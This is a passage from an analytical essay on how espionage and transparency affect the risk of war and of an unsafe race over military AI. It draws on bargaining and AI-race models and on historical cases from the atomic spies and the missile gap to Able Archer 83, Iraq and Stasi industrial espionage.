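The threshold of 0.31 also depends on the cost of an attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, as well as missile strikes, as possible preventive attacks on AI development, and notes that some of these would cost the attacker very little. If A could stop the programme through sabotage at a total cost of 0.1, without causing a war, it would act on a suspicion of little more than 6%. Mueller adds that small covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening retaliation because the attacker may expect to escape blame, though attacks that are easy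 to hide may also achieve less.

### If the rival can choose not to build

The models so far take B's programme as given. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) treats it as a decision and reaches a much more hopeful result about transparency. If everyone can see a state's military investments, peace prevails, because the state knows that trying to build a sudden advantage would provoke a preventive war. If investments might go undetected, a state may hope to finish a weapon before its rival notices, and the rival, aware of this temptation, may strike without conclusive evidence.

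The five-period example behaves the same way if the programme costs B 0.8 and B can decide whether to start it. This is a simplification, not Debs and Monteiro's own model. With a perfect spy, B knows that starting the programme would lead to war, so it doesn't start and there is no war. With no spy, both sides are again unpredictable in the only stable outcome. B builds 31% of the time and A attacks half the time, and in more than two-thirds of those attacks B has built nothing. A spy who is right 80% of the time lowers the chance of war from 0.5 to about 0.13, mostly because B now builds only one time in ten.

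So the effect of better spying again depends on whether the rival chooses how strong it is. Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth alone rarely causes large and rapid shifts, and that most come from military investment. Military AI fits neither category neatly. A ministry can cancel a programme for detecting submarines, but it would find it much harder to stop its country's technology companies from training better commercial models, some of which the armed forces will then adapt. The threat of attack can't deter a state from growth in power that it did not order and could stop only by giving up a great deal.

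*Hedging for Better Bets* questions how readily declining states attack. In its model, the two sides do not know whether their interests really conflict. The declining state can compete in limited ways short of war, which makes it less attractive for a hostile rising state to fake friendliness. Cooperation by the rising state then becomes believable evidence of good intentions, enough to stop the declining state from attacking even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war is rational in this model only when the declining state already knows that the rising state's aims are incompatible with its own. Spies therefore have reason to target a rival's intentions as well as its data centres.

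*Hedging for Better Bets* suggests that the five-period example is too pessimistic, since the example assumes that a strong B will take everything it can. But *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) finds that less probable but more extreme power shifts are the most dangerous, and people commonly imagine a secret AI breakthrough as a shift of that kind.

Statistical studies have been slow to settle whether shifts in power cause preventive war. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* argues that a proper test needs a measure of how leaders expected the balance of power to change, while the usual data record only the balance itself. This problem would be worse for military AI, because even the present balance is hard to measure.

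### Does it help racers to see each other?

In a second family of models, two states race to build a powerful technology and cut corners to win, risking an accident that harms both. These models are little help in predicting whether the states will fight, but they bear directly on whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's progress.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) set the pattern for models of AI races, and Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise its model. Each state has a research capability, drawn at random from a range such as 0 to 1, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A state receives 1 if its own deployment works, 0 if there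 is a disaster, and 1 minus a number called enmity if a rival's deployment works. At an enmity of 0.9, losing the race is nearly as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows any capability, even its own; each state knows only its own; or each state knows both. They say the third could describe a world in which espionage has made secrets impossible to keep.

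*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the state with the better performance always wins. When both capabilities are known, the leader needs only enough of an edge to stay in front, so its safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.9, a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.11, which means an 89% chance of disaster. A leader who is 0.45 ahead chooses 0.5, and one who is 0.9 or more ahead chooses complete safety. Knowing each other's capabilities therefore leads to low safety when the race is close and high safety when one state is far ahead.

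The formulas that Emery-Xu and colleagues give can be worked through for the case where the better performer always wins and enmity is 0.9. They produce these chances of disaster:

| Range of possible capabilities | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The bottom row reproduces the result *Racing to the Precipice* is known for, that mutual knowledge can make a race more dangerous when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that if each state knows only its own capability, a strong state expects to win and takes ample safety precautions, so the danger is mostly confined to races between two weak states. If both capabilities are public, two evenly matched strong states will also cut corners on safety.

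In the top row, where capabilities are close together, the two cases are almost equally dangerous. Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind gains little by taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the case where neither state knows anything is always at least as safe as the case where each knows its own strength.

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the better performer is only more likely to win, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it always wins. A parameter they call decisiveness, m, sets how much more likely. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As decisiveness falls, cutting corners on safety improves a state's odds less, so states invest more in safety, and this investment rises quickly when both capabilities are public. In the comparison that Emery-Xu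 and colleagues chart, mutual knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

The disagreement depends on whether a small lead in military AI reliably decides who wins, which nobody has measured. Danzig's view is that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well an organisation absorbs it. If so, a lead in models alone is unlikely to be decisive, because a state with a slightly worse model and a better-prepared army could easily win. Spying that reveals each side's progress would then probably make the race safer. But if the race depended on who first switched on a machine that could improve itself, a narrow lead might decide the outcome, and good spying on both sides could make the final stage very dangerous.

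Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close race, and President Eisenhower raised the American satellite programme from the low priority he had given it. South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were, did not start programmes of their own. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it, and each has other explanations. For example, South Africa's neighbours might not have built a bomb even if they had known.

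An experiment casts some doubt on the theory's prediction that a state which learns it is far behind will ease off. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate reward and faster progress, but raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. The risk in this game fell on the individual player, whereas in the race models it falls on everyone, and volunteers may not behave like governments. Still, if leaders behave similarly, a spy's report that a rival is well ahead could make the state that is behind more reckless.

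### Knowing whether the rival has slowed down

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, is useful for understanding hidden behaviour, though its model leaves out hidden strength. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to arrive gets a payoff A and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk. If only one accelerates, the slower country still arrives first with probability x, which is less than one half.

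If (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from being the only one to accelerate, is larger than c, each country should accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries accelerate and one where neither does, and each country wants to do what the other does.

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and x is 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 2. If c is 1, a country accelerates even when it knows for certain that its rival has not, so spying on the rival's pace changes nothing. If c is 3, two slow countries get 6 each, and a country that accelerates alone gets only 5. But if its rival accelerates, a country gets 1 by staying slow and 3 by accelerating too. It therefore stays slow only if it thinks the chance that its rival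 is accelerating is below one third. Here intelligence could keep both countries at the slower pace, and a false alarm could lead both to accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, and leave private information to later work. They still conclude that cooperation needs ways to verify what the other side is doing, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. Verification matters even more when countries choose their pace repeatedly, since a country can punish only the cheating it detects.

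The speed of detecting cheating matters in complicated ways. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a technology forward and raise the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The paper suggests that the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can stop, but only permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both soon stop, because a firm that stops knows that the other will see it and will have no reason to go on alone.

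If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops may be left behind for a long time, and racing until disaster strikes can become a stable outcome. Faster detection rules out that outcome but tempts each firm to wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When the firms also have moderate doubts about whether the rival would ever stop, improving detection can at first eliminate the outcome in which both stop immediately and restore it only once detection is fast enough. The half-reliable spy in the bargaining example had a similar effect on a cautious state.

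A companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again at will. The firms can sometimes keep to a safe pace because each fears setting off an unrestrained race. This becomes harder if a firm can hide new capabilities inside the company before releasing them, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. If the model is applied to states, espionage shortens this delay and counter-espionage lengthens it, so a state that used AI to seal its laboratories perfectly would also make it harder for a rival to trust an agreement to slow down.

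### What inspectors see

A state can also learn about a rival's programme through an agreement under which the rival discloses the information. In the five-period example, if B has no programme but A's suspicion is 0.4, A is about to attack. The attack would leave B with 2.0 instead of the 2.5 it gets in peace, so B has good reason to let inspectors in.

But inspectors who look hard enough to rule out a secret programme will also learn other things, such as where B keeps its forces and how its networks fit together, and this could improve A's prospects in war. If war would now give A 0.45 a period, A still prefers its half share, and inspection prevents an attack without B giving anything up. If war would give A 0.55, B has to raise A's share to that level to avoid an attack. B then keeps 2.25 over the five periods, which is still more than it would get if it were attacked without being inspected.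 Above 0.6, B would keep less than it could get by refusing the inspectors and fighting, so it will refuse them even though it has no secret programme.

In their chapter on governance in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call this transparency-security trade-off a core information problem for arms control. They refer readers to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Because of the trade-off, a refusal to be inspected, like heavy secrecy in general, is weak evidence of guilt.

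Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, where states can't resolve the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. AI's military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to examine it closely to tell them apart. It also runs through much of the economy and the armed forces, so close examination exposes a great deal. Ships and aircraft avoid this problem because the military versions look different from the civilian ones. Nuclear technology avoids it because it occupies a narrow niche, so an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks. To check what a general AI model is for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to consider that too much to reveal, and therefore dismiss proposals to copy the International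 Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

If AI lets an inspector draw more conclusions from the same visit, it can strengthen the evidence that B is complying but also reveal more about B's weaknesses. B gains only from tools that give inspectors the answer to the agreed question and nothing else.

### A cartel of AI powers

Vaynman and Volpe think limits on AI itself are hopeless, so they propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI recognisable. Members would agree that AI in weapons must have features that civilian AI need not have, such as a cryptographic watermark, separate chips, isolated networks and decisions that a person can trace. Regular audits would check for these features. Members would supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules, much as the exporting states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group require safeguards on the civilian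 nuclear technology they sell.

Their best precedent for deliberately creating a visible difference is the separation of missiles from space launchers. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed both in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved long-range missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads, which made the two easy to tell apart. Neither change was made for arms control, however. The military had its own reasons to build silos, and it's less clear why an army would accept markings that only help outsiders identify its systems.

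Vaynman and Volpe expect money to be companies' motive for accepting cartel rules. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they faced losses of up to $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. AI developers that want military contracts might accept cartel rules for similar reasons.

The proposed watermark can identify a system as military, but its absence doesn't show that a system is civilian, so a state could cheat by leaving it off. Finding the unmarked system would require the broad inspection that the cartel was meant to make unnecessary. The audits would also be intrusive, because an auditor who examined a rival's military AI closely enough to confirm that its decisions are traceable would see something worth stealing.

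Vaynman and Volpe also assume that AI breakthroughs will stay fairly visible because commercial firms lead the field and like publicity. They concede that this commercial activity could serve as cover for military work.

Vaynman and Volpe's own conditions for the cartel are its most serious limit. It can work only if cheating gives a member a small advantage that doesn't stay secret for long, if being first to general AI does not let a state eliminate its adversaries, and if the rules do not force companies to reveal information that leaves them exposed. Vaynman and Volpe think these conditions are plausible because they expect the United States and China to stay roughly level. But if any lead would be small and short-lived, A has little reason to attack B even without a cartel. If the lead could be large and sudden, as in the five-period example, both sides would badly want the agreement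 but could not safely sign it.

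## Historical cases and statistics on intelligence and war

In the models, a spy can prevent a war or start one, depending on which side learns something, how accurate the report is and whether the rival can respond. Governments have faced all of these situations since 1941, when Soviet agents began reporting on the atomic bomb. Historians mostly study crises that frightened people or ended badly, so famous cases can show what leaders did with the information they had, but not how often spying helps. Statistical studies cover far more countries and years, but their measures are much cruder.

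### The atomic bomb: a secret copied

Britain secretly decided in 1941 to begin research on an atomic bomb, and within days an informant in its civil service had told the Soviet Union, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Soviet spies then learned of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, before the FBI did. The most useful of them was almost certainly Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* explains that Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had played a major part in developing it.

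A 1944 internal history of the American atomic bomb project claimed that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. But the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1951) later reported that Soviet agents had penetrated the joint American, British and Canadian projects. The committee added that, as far as anyone knew, American defences had held since 1946. Counter-espionage services can rarely claim more than that, because guards cannot tell a laboratory with an undetected spy from one with no spy. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* recounts that Theodore Hall, another of the atomic spies, admitted what he had done only after the US government declassified decoded Soviet messages that identified him.

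The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. He also stresses that the programme was short of uranium, a problem that stolen designs could not solve. In July 1949, American intelligence agencies still thought that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. They learned of the test only when an aircraft collected radioactive debris.

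The United States was about to lose its nuclear monopoly, which looks like the situation in which a declining state should attack, but it did not use the bomb to keep the monopoly. One reason may be that its leaders believed they had several more years. In the five-period example, A likewise does best to wait if it expects B's programme to succeed late. Other reasons for restraint included a small arsenal and a public tired of war. In April 1950, after the Soviet test, the policy paper NSC 68 considered preventive war and rejected it.

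The discovery of the spying influenced American weapons policy. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and six weeks later President Truman ordered an all-out programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed hardest for that weapon, thought it ironic that the man who gave away the atomic secrets had also influenced this decision (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Many people believe that Fuchs also gave the Soviets useful hydrogen-bomb secrets, but Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, called that story nonsense. Truman's government knew that a spy had been inside its laboratory, but this was much less informative than knowing what the Soviets had managed to do with his reports.

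Soviet possession of the bomb may also have made one war more likely. In April 1950 Stalin agreed to let North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, invade the South. According to a Soviet record of their talks, which historians published after the Cold War, Stalin argued that the Americans were now less likely to intervene, partly because the Soviet Union had the bomb. He added that information from the United States confirmed this reluctance. That information was probably right when he received it. Washington had left South Korea outside its announced defence line in Asia, and changed its mind within days of the June invasion. Even complete knowledge of American plans for Korea would have misled Stalin in April, because the Americans did not yet know they would fight.

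### Bombers and missiles that were not there

In the 1950s the Soviet Union tried to hide weakness. At an air show in 1955 it reportedly flew the same few new heavy bombers past foreign guests more than once. American analysts combined such sightings with guesses about factory space and predicted a force of several hundred heavy bombers within a few years. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 at the end of the decade.

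The U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. According to the CIA's history of the programme, its photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed none of the new Soviet jet bombers. President Eisenhower could therefore resist calls for a much larger bomber force, but he could not show his critics the evidence because he kept the flights secret.

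The same thing happened with missiles on a larger scale. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s, and Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap". The U-2 could not settle the question because it had photographed only part of the country, and the flights ended after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Its replacement was Corona, a satellite that photographed the ground and dropped its film back to Earth. The encyclopedia article *Satellites, Spy* records that the first twelve attempts failed before one succeeded in August 1960.

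In June 1961 the official American estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September it had fallen to between 10 and 25, after the United States obtained photographs of much more of the Soviet Union and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the West. The Soviets actually had only a handful.

These pictures corrected a serious error and showed American leaders that they did not need to fear an imminent Soviet first strike. But Kennedy had already expanded the American missile programme, partly because of the false estimate, and his administration did not cut it back when the estimate was corrected.

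In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the US deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, learned from the speech that his missile bluff had failed. The two sides now roughly agreed on the balance of power, which should have made bargaining easier, but Khrushchev then tried to change the balance. In 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach much of the United States. Historians disagree about how far he wanted to repair the imbalance and how far he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but most include both motives. U-2 spy planes photographed the missiles before they were all ready, which gave Kennedy several days to choose a blockade over an air strike.

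So the same kind of intelligence reassured one government, embarrassed another into a gamble and then helped limit the damage. In the strait illustration, a B whose weakness is exposed accepts a smaller share, but Khrushchev also had the option of becoming stronger quickly.

### RYaN and Able Archer

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, launched a programme to search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear strike. It was called RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Moscow told its officers abroad to watch for things like lights burning late in ministries, unusual blood-donor drives and the movements of senior officials. One list that survives in East German files has 292 indicators.

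Monitoring a long list of ordinary events produces false alarms by chance. If each of 292 indicators had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of looking suspicious in a given week for innocent reasons, about 15 would look suspicious each week on average.

Officers in the field had little reason to filter out alarming reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, reported that his colleagues sent Moscow alarming details they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the details as confirmation and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he thought the exercise was a waste of time but carried out the orders.

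According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB used a computer model that combined some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into one score for Soviet strength relative to the United States, whose score was fixed at 100. Soviet specialists thought their country was safe at about 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was about 45.

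A score like that could at most measure the balance of power, but the Politburo wanted to know whether the Americans intended to attack. The score could help answer that question only on the assumption that the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead. Soviet leaders had made this assumption themselves, and the declining score they got from the computer was the same assumption expressed as a number. The model is the closest Cold War equivalent of an AI system for strategic warning. Its weakness was the theory its builders had put into it, which better data on either side's strength would not have corrected.

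In an exercise called Able Archer 83, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a war with the Soviet bloc. Tensions were already high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. American intelligence saw the Soviets put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the Western alert level in response. In a memorandum that the State Department published in 2021, he reported that the Soviet alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

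Researchers still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. A CIA-led estimate in May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent conflict. The 1990 advisory board disagreed, writing that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" without knowing it. Nate Jones, who spent years getting documents on the exercise declassified, accepts the board's view in *Able Archer 83* (2016). Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles, historians who worked in Eastern archives, disagree. Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYaN was still far from fully working in 1983 and that the Warsaw Pact's records show no sign that leaders expected an attack.

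Both sides have a point, but about different people. Some Soviet air units clearly took precautions, while nobody has found a document showing that Andropov, the gravely ill Soviet leader, thought war was coming. A precaution can still be dangerous if the other side responds to it, which is why Perroots's caution mattered. He chose it without knowing how seriously the Soviets were taking the exercise.

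Gordievsky's reports told the British and then the Americans that some Soviet officials feared an attack, which satellites could not have shown. A week after the exercise, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in America had such plans. In January 1984 he made a noticeably milder speech about relations with Moscow. Historians disagree about how much of the change came from the scare, since his officials had begun planning a softer approach earlier. The case still supports the claim in *Hedging for Better Bets* that a rival's intentions are worth spying on.

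### Iraq, where there was nothing to find

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and to let inspectors check. That summer Iraqi officials secretly destroyed most of the stockpiles without inspectors present and with few usable records, so Iraq could not later prove that it had largely complied.

UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and Western agencies lost most of their ability to observe the country. In October 2002 an American National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the intelligence agencies, stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing and expanding its banned weapons programmes. Some agencies disagreed about the nuclear programme. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, to whom the Americans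 had almost no direct access. He later admitted that he had made the story up.

Satellites made matters worse in one respect. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which investigated the failure for the American president and reported in 2005, found that analysts had noticed more activity at suspected chemical sites after the United States began photographing those sites more often. More frequent photographs can show more trucks even when traffic has not increased. A government that uses AI to process far more images could repeat this mistake unless it adjusts for how often it looks.

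The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had not cleared himself because he wanted Iran to go on believing he might have weapons of mass destruction. On this account, the bluff that deterred Iran also provoked the United States. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) uses captured Iraqi records to argue that the ambiguity was much more forced on him than chosen. By the mid-1990s, it says, his government wanted sanctions lifted but feared that admitting past cheating would bring punishment instead, and it struggled to make frightened officials cooperate with inspectors.

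Iraq also had a reason to obstruct inspectors that was unrelated to weapons: it suspected them of collecting intelligence on Saddam's security services. In the late 1990s, American officials did use the inspections for that purpose. This is a clear example of the transparency-security trade-off that Vaynman and Volpe describe. A CIA review from 2006 admitted that analysts had mistaken Iraq's efforts to protect the regime for efforts to protect weapons. When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, American leaders took this as further evidence of concealment. No inspection result could have changed the minds of analysts who would also have counted a discovery as proof.

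The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Debs and Monteiro treat the war as an attack on a weapons programme that was only suspected. It is uncertain whether good intelligence would have prevented it. According to the minutes of a British cabinet-level meeting in July 2002, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported that Washington had come to see military action as inevitable and was fitting the intelligence to the policy. If so, proof that Iraq's bunkers were empty would have embarrassed the American government but might not have stopped the invasion.

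In both RYaN and the Iraq estimate, intelligence agencies were looking for something that did not exist. A state can answer a question about bombers by photographing bases, but to confirm that a rival has no secret plan or laboratory, it has to look everywhere, and every place it can't look remains suspicious.

### Do states with satellites fight less?

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, used data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 to test whether reconnaissance satellites reduce serious fighting. Militarised disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. Early and Gartzke report in an article for the Lowy Institute that the result holds after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

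Their explanation rests on the openness of satellite spying as well as the information it provides. A state that knows it is being watched also knows that a surprise attack probably won't be a surprise, so it has less to gain by attacking, and the watcher has less reason to strike first out of fear. They accept that satellites help an attacker too, but they think an advantage that everybody can see and nobody can quickly undo tends to win concessions without a war.

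The missile-gap story fits this well, and it shows an order of events that a statistical correlation lacks, because the estimates fell after the pictures came in. Other evidence fits less well. According to a Federation of American Scientists account of satellites in the 1991 Gulf War, the Soviets and French stopped giving Iraq military support and imagery after it invaded Kuwait. The United States then had a temporary monopoly on regular views of the battlefield, which contributed to its victory. In that case, one-sided intelligence helped the better-informed side fight. Being watched also did not deter Russia, which attacked Ukraine in February 2022 after commercial satellites had shown its troops gathering at the border for months. Gartzke and Early have argued that satellite images made aggression less useful by helping Ukrainian soldiers see where Russia was preparing to strike.

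The study's main weakness is that states with satellites are unusual. The Federation of American Scientists observes that only two countries had them through nearly all of the Cold War. Most countries that acquired them then or in the 1990s also had nuclear weapons and large conventional forces. A statistical control can separate the effect of satellites from that of nuclear weapons only if enough states have one without the other, and for most of the period very few did. The Soviet Union and the United States avoided direct war for many reasons, and because those two countries supply much of the evidence on satellites, it is hard to tell from the data which reasons mattered.

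Counting the disputes is also difficult. Early and Gartzke's study and the secret-alliance study described below both use a standard data set of militarised disputes. Gibler and Little show in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001* that this data set mixes military actions by one state against another with cases where a government protested because a foreign state had targeted its private citizens. They find that this mixture biases most analyses of conflict, and argue that keeping only fatal disputes does not fix the problem. According to a related note from the University of Alabama, keeping only disputes with military deaths discards crises that could easily have become wars, such as the Berlin Blockade.

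Such a filter would also miss Able Archer, because nobody died in the exercise. If the alarming reading of 1983 is right, the most dangerous week of the decade took place between two countries that both had excellent satellites, yet the satellite study would classify it as peace.

### Secret alliances

In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, Bas and Schub (2016) use secret alliances as a measure of private information, since rivals can't see them. If both sides have secret promises of help, both may be too confident to settle. Bas and Schub match alliance records to the onset of conflicts between states and find that conflict is more likely where secret pacts give states this hidden strength.

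This is a close test of Fearon's first explanation for war, because an ally's secret promise plays the same role in the model as a secret way of finding submarines. The result also fits the satellite study, which found less fighting where strength was more visible, while this one found more fighting where more strength was hidden.

The main problem with this finding is that states sometimes sign secret alliances because they already intend to fight. In April 1866 Prussia and Italy secretly agreed that Italy would join a war against Austria if Prussia started one within three months, which it did. Austria's ignorance of the alliance was not the only cause of that war, since Prussia wanted the war and arranged the alliance to win it. Researchers can control for rivalry and the balance of forces, but not for a leader's private plans. Secret treaties were also common in European diplomacy before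 1918, and historians can count only those that were later disclosed. The finding therefore offers suggestive but rather remote evidence about military AI.

### What East Germany gained by stealing

Neither of those studies measures how much a state gains from the information its spies steal. East Germany's gains can be measured because the records of its security service, the Stasi, survived. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses a Stasi database of the scientific and technical information that informants in the West sent home. The working paper of the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Stasi staff had labelled each item with keywords when it arrived, and Glitz and Meyersson matched 151,627 items to 16 branches of industry.

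Glitz and Meyersson then asked whether stolen information narrowed West Germany's lead in total factor productivity, meaning how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. For each branch, they related the change in the gap over three years to the amount of information received in the previous three, relative to the branch's output. They controlled for lasting differences between branches, changes that affected all branches at once, the size of the gap at the start, and each side's patent applications, a stand-in for its own research.

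The working paper found that one standard deviation more information, about 1.4 extra items per million euros of output, reduced the gap by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF (2022), a Washington technology-policy think tank, gives 7.3 points for the published version. The published paper estimates that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Equivalently, spying left it about 15% higher than it would have been. *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), from the American Economic Association, gives this 15% figure and puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

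These are large gains for a service whose science and technology section had about 260 full-time staff, and they went mostly to industries that were already close to the West German technological frontier. Relatively few high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit. The working paper estimated that without the espionage, West Germany's lead in electronics in 1989 would have been 562% instead of 416%. Factories could also request specific technology. In November 1986 the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, and Stasi sources delivered the manufacturing technology within two years.

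East Germany might have sent more spies into industries that it expected to catch up with West Germany anyway, which would make espionage look more effective than it was. Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out in two ways. First, they counted only information from informants who were already in place when the data begin. Second, they used the changes in espionage that occurred when informants suddenly stopped reporting, which they assumed were unrelated to planning. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. However, Glitz and Meyersson could not confirm the second method's assumption because they could not find out why the informants stopped. A placebo test is more reassuring, since East German spying had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries.

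The working paper by Glitz and Meyersson also found that stealing technology tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, working from Stasi files, went further and judged the effort a failure, because the secrecy that stealing required clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson disagree with her overall verdict, and their data support them on productivity. But East Germany was still far behind the West in 1989, despite the spying they measured.

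In both the atomic case and the study, the value of stolen information depended on the recipient's own skills and resources. Soviet physicists could use what Fuchs sent because they were good physicists, and they still needed uranium. East German industry gained most where it could already nearly do the work. If military AI follows the same rule, stealing a frontier model would help a state with strong engineers and plenty of chips far more than a state with neither. The study doesn't measure military gains directly. Although keywords about weapons, such as "Military Technology", were among the most common in the Stasi's files, the study excluded material that belonged only to the military and aerospace sectors because it had no output figures for them.

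### Why counting missiles may be a poor guide

The best historical argument that intelligence has a calming effect comes from satellite monitoring of missiles, but software lacks most of the features that made this monitoring work.

A satellite keeps working after the rival finds out about it. Early and Gartzke contrast this with network intrusion, which works only while it stays secret. An intruder can't deter an attacker who doesn't know that anyone is watching.

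By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted satellite spying enough to promise, in their first treaties limiting nuclear weapons, not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification. No such agreement protects network intrusion, and one would be hard to write because an intruder who can read a network can often damage it too.

Missile forces also change slowly. Building a silo takes months, so a photograph from last week is nearly as good as one from today, and analysts in 1961 could trust a count assembled over a year. But a military can replace the model inside a drone or a targeting system in an afternoon, with no visible change to the hardware. Satellites can still photograph data centres, but the outside of a building reveals little about the work inside, as was the case with Iraq's suspected weapons plants.

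The most awkward difference is that stealing a model's weights lets the thief use the model, while photographing a missile only provides information about it. The Stasi's informants are a closer precedent for this kind of spying than the Corona satellites. The satellite study is the strongest statistical evidence that monitoring prevents war, but it has little bearing on the theft of weights.

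## What can be learned from public traces and official disclosure

The satellites that settled the missile gap debate belonged to governments, which kept the photographs secret. Commercial companies now sell satellite images to anyone, and private researchers use them to estimate how much computing power a country has. Other researchers read army tenders, patents and test scores. This research involves no theft and rivals know it goes on, so it has some of the openness that Early and Gartzke think makes satellites calming, though rivals can also decide what to leave in view.

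### Estimating compute from satellite images

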